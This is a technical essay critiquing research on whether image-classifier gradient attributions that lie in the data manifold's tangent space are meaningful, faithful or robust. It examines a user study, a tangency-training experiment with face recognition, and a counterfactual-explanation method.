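The last row comes from an experiment by Bordt and colleagues, who treated each pixel $i$ as a unit vector $e_i$ and computed its tangent fraction, $\|P_x e_i\|$, which is large if nearby images on the manifold vary a lot at that pixel. The calculation doesn't use a classifier, yet on the generated digits it ranked the pixels better than any gradient-based method they tried, as measured by ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and retrains. A map can therefore locate the informative pixels without containing any information about the model. Bordt and colleagues add that the ranking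 would fail on images with an irrelevant object, such as those in BlockMNIST.

They sometimes mix up the meanings themselves. In scans for diabetic eye disease, they write that the gradient and some other methods "wrongly focus on the pupil", while SmoothGrad highlights regions away from it. But if the classifier does rely on the pupil, the gradient correctly reveals a fault in the classifier. A doctor deciding whether to trust the classifier would need to see the gradient map, even though it looks wrong.

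### What 30 students preferred

Bordt and colleagues also surveyed 30 students, recruited by email, most of whom had no experience with machine learning. They showed the students pairs of pictures without mentioning explanations or manifolds. The students could choose either picture or call the two similar. In the table, "attribution" means the gradient or a map derived from it, and the last column is the remainder.

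| Pair | Question | Mean tangent fractions | Chose the more tangent kind | Chose the less tangent kind | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent and off-manifold part of an attribution, digits | Which is more structured? | 1 and 0 | 580 | 0 | 20 |
| Two random attributions for the same digit | Which is more structured? | 0.38 and 0.32 | 315 | 143 | 142 |
| Gradient times image, and plain gradient, CIFAR-10 | Which better highlights the object? | 0.43 and 0.27 | 217 | 36 | 47 |

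The score of 580 to 0 reflects the decoder more than the classifier. At each generated digit, the tangent space consists of the weighted sums of ten pictures, one for each number in the code. Each picture shows a small change to the handwriting, so any weighted sum of them will look like pen strokes. The students would probably have preferred pure noise too if it had been projected onto the tangent space. A useful control would have been to compare the tangent part of a gradient with the tangent part of random noise.

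The instructions also nearly gave the answer away. They showed the students randomly placed blue and red dots as an example of an unstructured picture. Bordt and colleagues describe the off-manifold parts of the attributions as unrelated spots of positive and negative attribution, which their figures show in red and blue.

The comparison of two random attributions is better evidence that attributions become more meaningful to people as they become more tangent. The tangent fractions differed by only 0.06 on average, yet when people expressed a preference, they chose the more tangent map 69% of the time. However, the maps came from different methods, and the method that produced the most tangent maps on these digits multiplies the gradient by the image. The background of a digit image is close to zero, so this product is nearly blank outside the digit and shows the digit's shape whatever the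 classifier has learned.

The CIFAR-10 comparison has the same problem, since one of the two maps contains a copy of the photograph. Its 300 decisions also cover only 15 cases, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent results.

None of the tasks required the students to judge whether a map shows what the classifier uses, and they had no way of knowing. The study supports the claim that people see more structure in maps that lie closer to the tangent space. It offers some evidence that these maps highlight the object better, but no evidence that they are more faithful to the model.

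### A tangent gradient can be uninformative

Bordt and colleagues themselves give the simplest argument that lying in the tangent space is not enough to make an explanation meaningful. A random vector from the tangent space looks structured but has no connection with the model. Used as an explanation, it fails a basic sanity check that replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and tests whether the explanation changes.

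Hypothesis 1 is about gradients, which always have a connection with their model, but even a gradient can lie on the signal manifold without resembling the class. Suppose the images of a digit vary in two tangent directions, one that gradually turns a 3 into an 8 and one that slants the digit without changing its class. A classifier whose gradient is $(1, 5)$ in these two directions responds mostly to slant, and its gradient map looks like a sheared digit. The map is structured and faithful to the classifier, but most of it is irrelevant to the label. Definition 3 does not exclude this case, because slanting a digit changes the same pixels as altering its shape, and a mask keeps or drops whole pixels.

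An accurate classifier is unlikely to rely on slant, because the training images vary in slant and the classification loss discourages it. This is probably why the tangent parts of the gradients in the digit experiments are often explanatory as well as structured. For a 3, for example, the regions that would complete an 8 have negative values. Much of this explanatory value comes from the classifier's accuracy on varied data, and tangency alone would not provide it.

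Defining the signal more narrowly, as the directions along which the class probabilities change, could address the objection to Hypothesis 1. The subspace definition that Srinivas and colleagues leave to future work might allow this. The hypothesis would then be more plausible but closer to a tautology, because it would mean that gradients look like class features when they point along class features.

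### An off-manifold gradient can be faithful

The argument that a gradient can be meaningful without lying in the tangent space depends on what one wants explained. According to Bordt and colleagues, the off-manifold part of an attribution is not an explanation, even if the model responds strongly to it, because it describes changes that lead to unnatural images.

For differences between real images this is reasonable. If $x$ and $y$ are nearby images on a smooth manifold, then $y - x$ is almost tangent, and

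$$f(y) - f(x) \approx g^\top (y - x) \approx g_{\text{on}}^\top (y - x)$$

The off-manifold part has almost no influence on why the classifier treats one of these images differently from the other.

The off-manifold part of the gradient matters a lot when the input is not a clean image. Suppose the gradient is $(0.1, 10)$, with the tangent direction first, and a faulty camera shifts a photograph by 0.1 in the off-manifold direction. The output changes by 1, while a tangent shift of the same length would change it by 0.01. If the classifier fails on this photograph, a map that shows only the tangent part of the gradient will hide the cause. A map of the full gradient is still correct, though people may not be able to read it.

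An off-manifold gradient can show what matters for the label. In the earlier example of two classes on parallel lines, the Bayes-optimal gradient is normal to both lines.

A picture can also look structured without lying in the tangent space. On a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, the weighted sums of the 100 smoothest wave patterns are all smooth pictures, and they form a 100-dimensional space. The tangent space at a generated digit has 10 dimensions, so at least 90 dimensions of smooth pictures are orthogonal to it. The user study's instructions used a letter "A" as the example of a *structured* picture. At an image of a 3, that A is probably mostly off the manifold, since no small change in the handwriting would draw an A over the digit. Off-manifold vectors usually look like static because most of the roughly one thousand off-manifold directions consist of fine detail, not because leaving the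 manifold destroys structure.

So a gradient does not have to lie in the tangent space to be meaningful in any of the three senses. Lying there is enough to make it look structured, at least on the generated digits, but not to make it show what the classifier uses or what matters for the label. Still, for a reasonably accurate network, a gradient that lies closer to the tangent space will tend to contain less noise and more of what distinguishes real images.

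### Training a network to have tangent gradients

Comparing existing networks or maps can't show whether tangency itself makes gradients look meaningful. A better test is to train for it directly, as in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, the intended objective is

$$\ell(f(x), y) - \beta\, \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{\|P_x \nabla_x z_i\|}{\|\nabla_x z_i\|}$$

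The second term rewards a high average tangent fraction, with weight $\beta$ and tangent spaces from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

This objective needs one projection per class for every image, so the experiments used a cheaper one that projects only the *sum* of the logit gradients:

$$\ell(f(x), y) - \beta\, \frac{\|P_x \sum_i \nabla_x z_i\|}{\|\sum_i \nabla_x z_i\|}$$

The paper justifies the replacement with an incorrect proof that, for logit gradients of equal length, the tangent fraction of the sum never exceeds the average fraction. For a counterexample, suppose the tangent line is horizontal and two logits have gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$. Each has a tangent fraction of 0.6, but their sum, $(6, 0)$, has a fraction of 1. The proof replaces the length of the summed gradient with a larger number, which reverses the inequality.

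The error matters because the difference between the two gradients, $(0, 8)$, determines the choice between the classes, and it lies entirely off the manifold. The objective that takes less compute can therefore reach its maximum even when the classifier's decision depends only on off-manifold changes. As with the summed gradients in the CIFAR-10 comparison, the sum is the part of the logits that does not affect the predicted probabilities.

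In practice, the training did change more than that part, because accuracy fell. The experiments fine-tuned two face-recognition networks on photographs of 100 people at 64 by 64 pixels. For one of them, the paper gives these results:

| Tangent fraction | Tangent share of squared length | Test accuracy | Reconstructions that match the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (before) | 3% | 96.5% | 77.9% |
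| 0.253 | 6% | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| 0.339 | 11% | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.406 | 16% | 91.8% | 69.7% |

The random baseline here is probably about 0.14, since Stable Diffusion's autoencoder normally encodes an image of this size as 256 numbers. The initial gradients were therefore barely better than random. Even the most aligned network had 84% of its squared gradient norm off the manifold.

As the tangent fraction rose, recognizable facial features appeared in the gradient maps. This positive result comes from the closest thing to a causal test of whether tangency makes gradients look meaningful. But it was judged by looking at example maps, and the manifold comes from an image generator, so training towards it may simply favour smooth patterns.

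The loss of almost five points of accuracy seems to conflict with Argument 1, which implies that a network can give up off-manifold sensitivity without losing accuracy. The loss could come from the flawed objective, from fine-tuning on only about 2,700 images, or from a general-purpose autoencoder that misses details that identify a face. High accuracy did not bring alignment either, since the tangent fraction stayed about the same across networks with different test accuracies. This is consistent with the theorem by Bordt and colleagues that a perfect classifier can have a badly aligned gradient.

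The last column of the table measures how much a network reveals about its training data. Someone with full access to a classifier can try to reconstruct what the people in its training photographs look like, and a separate network then checks whether the reconstructions match. Moderate alignment raised this measure slightly, by about three percentage points. At the highest alignment it fell below its original level, which the paper attributes to the networks' lower accuracy.

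This is a privacy cost, and also indirect evidence that aligned gradients contain more information about what each class looks like. It is not evidence that off-manifold components had been in the way. The reconstructions are confined to the outputs of an image generator $G$ with Jacobian $J$, so the gradient influences them only through $J^\top g$. Since the columns of $J$ are tangent to the generator's surface,

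$$J^\top g = J^\top (g_{\text{on}} + g_{\text{off}}) = J^\top g_{\text{on}}$$

Deleting the off-manifold part of the gradient would change nothing. If aligned networks reveal more, their training must have changed the tangent part, and the tangent fraction does not measure what that part contains.

### Whether tangent gradients make a network robust

Robust training makes gradients more tangent, and some evidence suggests that training for tangency also makes networks more robust. *Persistent Classification* reports that adding its alignment measure to the training objective increased robustness. Ganz and colleagues also found that robustness increased when they trained for perceptual alignment, a related but different target.

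Tangency cannot be the whole reason. Let $m$ be the difference between the logits of the predicted class and a competing class, and let $g$ be the gradient of this difference. To first order, the shortest perturbation that closes the gap has length

$$\frac{m}{\|g\|}$$

Tangency restricts the direction of $g$, but this formula contains only its length. For example, let two classes lie on the horizontal axis of the plane, at $x_1 \le -1$ and $x_1 \ge 1$. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1 - 0.99$ makes no errors, and its gradient, $(1, 0)$, is exactly tangent. Yet a step of just over 0.01 from the point $(1, 0)$ changes the predicted class.

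In this example the dangerous step runs along the manifold, but tangency at the data points does not even protect against off-manifold perturbations. Consider a classifier that decides by the sign of

$$x_1\,(1 - 10{,}000\, x_2^2)$$

On the horizontal axis, $x_2 = 0$, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero and the gradient is again $(1, 0)$. Its tangent fraction is 1 at every data point. But once $x_2$ exceeds 0.01, the sign flips for every image of both classes.

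A limit on the gradient's length throughout a neighbourhood of an image guarantees robustness. If $\|g\| \le L$ everywhere within a distance $m/L$ of the image, no perturbation shorter than $m/L$ can close the gap $m$. This condition does not depend on the gradient's direction. The classifier for the two parallel lines satisfies it well if the lines are far apart, even though its gradient is normal to both.

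Alignment training can still help if it shortens the gradient as a side effect. Since $\|g\| = \|g_{\text{on}}\|/t$, where $t$ is the tangent fraction, raising $t$ from 0.31 to 0.68 while the tangent part stays the same reduces the gradient's length by more than half, so the first-order distance to the decision boundary grows by a factor of 2.2. But a network can also raise $t$ by lengthening the tangent part, which brings no such benefit, and an objective based only on the tangent fraction rewards both equally. An experiment would have to record the gradient's length relative to the logit difference to tell which happened, preferably at perturbed images as well as clean ones.

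### The hypothesis as a premise in 2026

Zaher and colleagues use off-manifold robustness to help justify a new method. A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision is a similar image that the classifier assigns to another class, such as a cat picture altered until the classifier labels it a dog. An adversarial example also fits this description, so the result depends on how one measures similarity.

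Their method measures it with the internal activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is separate from the classifier they want to explain. It connects the original image to a real image of the target class by a path of codes $c_0, \dots, c_T$ for an image generator $G$. With $h_k$ for the activations of layer $k$ and $w_k$ for that layer's weight, it then minimizes a quantity proportional to

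$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k} w_k\, \|h_k(G(c_{i+1})) - h_k(G(c_i))\|^2$$

This makes the images along the path change as gradually as possible as measured by the robust network. A further stage moves the endpoint closer to the original image, while a classification loss keeps it in the target class.

Zaher and colleagues justify using a robust network by citing Srinivas and colleagues as showing that gradients must lie approximately in the tangent space if a network is more robust off the manifold than on it. This overstates Theorem 1, which under that condition guarantees a tangent fraction of only 0.71, or much less if the perturbations have equal length. The theorem also applies to a single output, while the method uses thousands of hidden activations. A logit's gradient can be tangent even if the gradients of the activations behind it are not. For example, if the tangent space is the first axis,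 two activations with gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, neither of which is tangent, add up to a logit with the tangent gradient $(2, 0)$.

More importantly, the method doesn't use off-manifold robustness, the property cited to support it. Every image in the formula is an output of $G$, so the calculation never involves the robust network's response to changes that lead off the generator's surface. The method needs activations that distinguish meaningful from meaningless changes *along* that surface, which off-manifold robustness does not provide.

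The generator also produces unrealistic images, so the relevant manifold could be the smaller set of realistic ones. Zaher and colleagues seem to mean this smaller set when they call some results of rival methods "off-manifold", even though those results are also outputs of the generator. But off-manifold robustness would then work against the method. They write that the method heavily penalizes directions suppressed by robust training, but their formula does the opposite, because a change that barely affects the activations adds almost nothing to the sum. If a network were perfectly insensitive to off-manifold changes, the path could leave the realistic images without penalty.

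The method may therefore work for other reasons. Robust activations could simply measure visual similarity better, and there is some support for this. When Zaher and colleagues interpolated between images using the same layers of an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, the ordinary network's paths had more fading and abrupt changes of class. The method also starts with a real image of the target class at the far end of the path, while competing methods start from the original image alone. Zaher and colleagues call this starting point critical. Neither advantage depends on tangent gradients, so the method's success does not test the hypothesis.

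Their results on animal faces bear on whether tangency is enough to make a gradient meaningful to people. One of their scores measures how well the change from the original image to the counterfactual aligns with the manifold under ordinary pixel distances. Another, the semantic margin, is positive if the counterfactual lies among real images of the target class, as measured with robust features.

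| Method | Alignment with the manifold | Semantic margin | Classifier changes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSGD | 0.17 | −0.14 | 92% |
| REVISE | 0.21 | −0.48 | 98% |
| PCG (the new method) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 95% |
| RSGD-C | 0.68 | 0.05 | 94% |
| RSGD | 0.82 | 0.03 | 96% |

Both methods with low alignment have negative margins. Of the three with higher alignment, only the least aligned has a clearly positive margin. This pattern is consistent with the claim by Bordt and colleagues that alignment is necessary but not sufficient. The support is weak because it comes from five methods on one dataset and concerns whole changes between images, not gradients. The margin also favours the new method, which optimizes its paths in a similar feature space.
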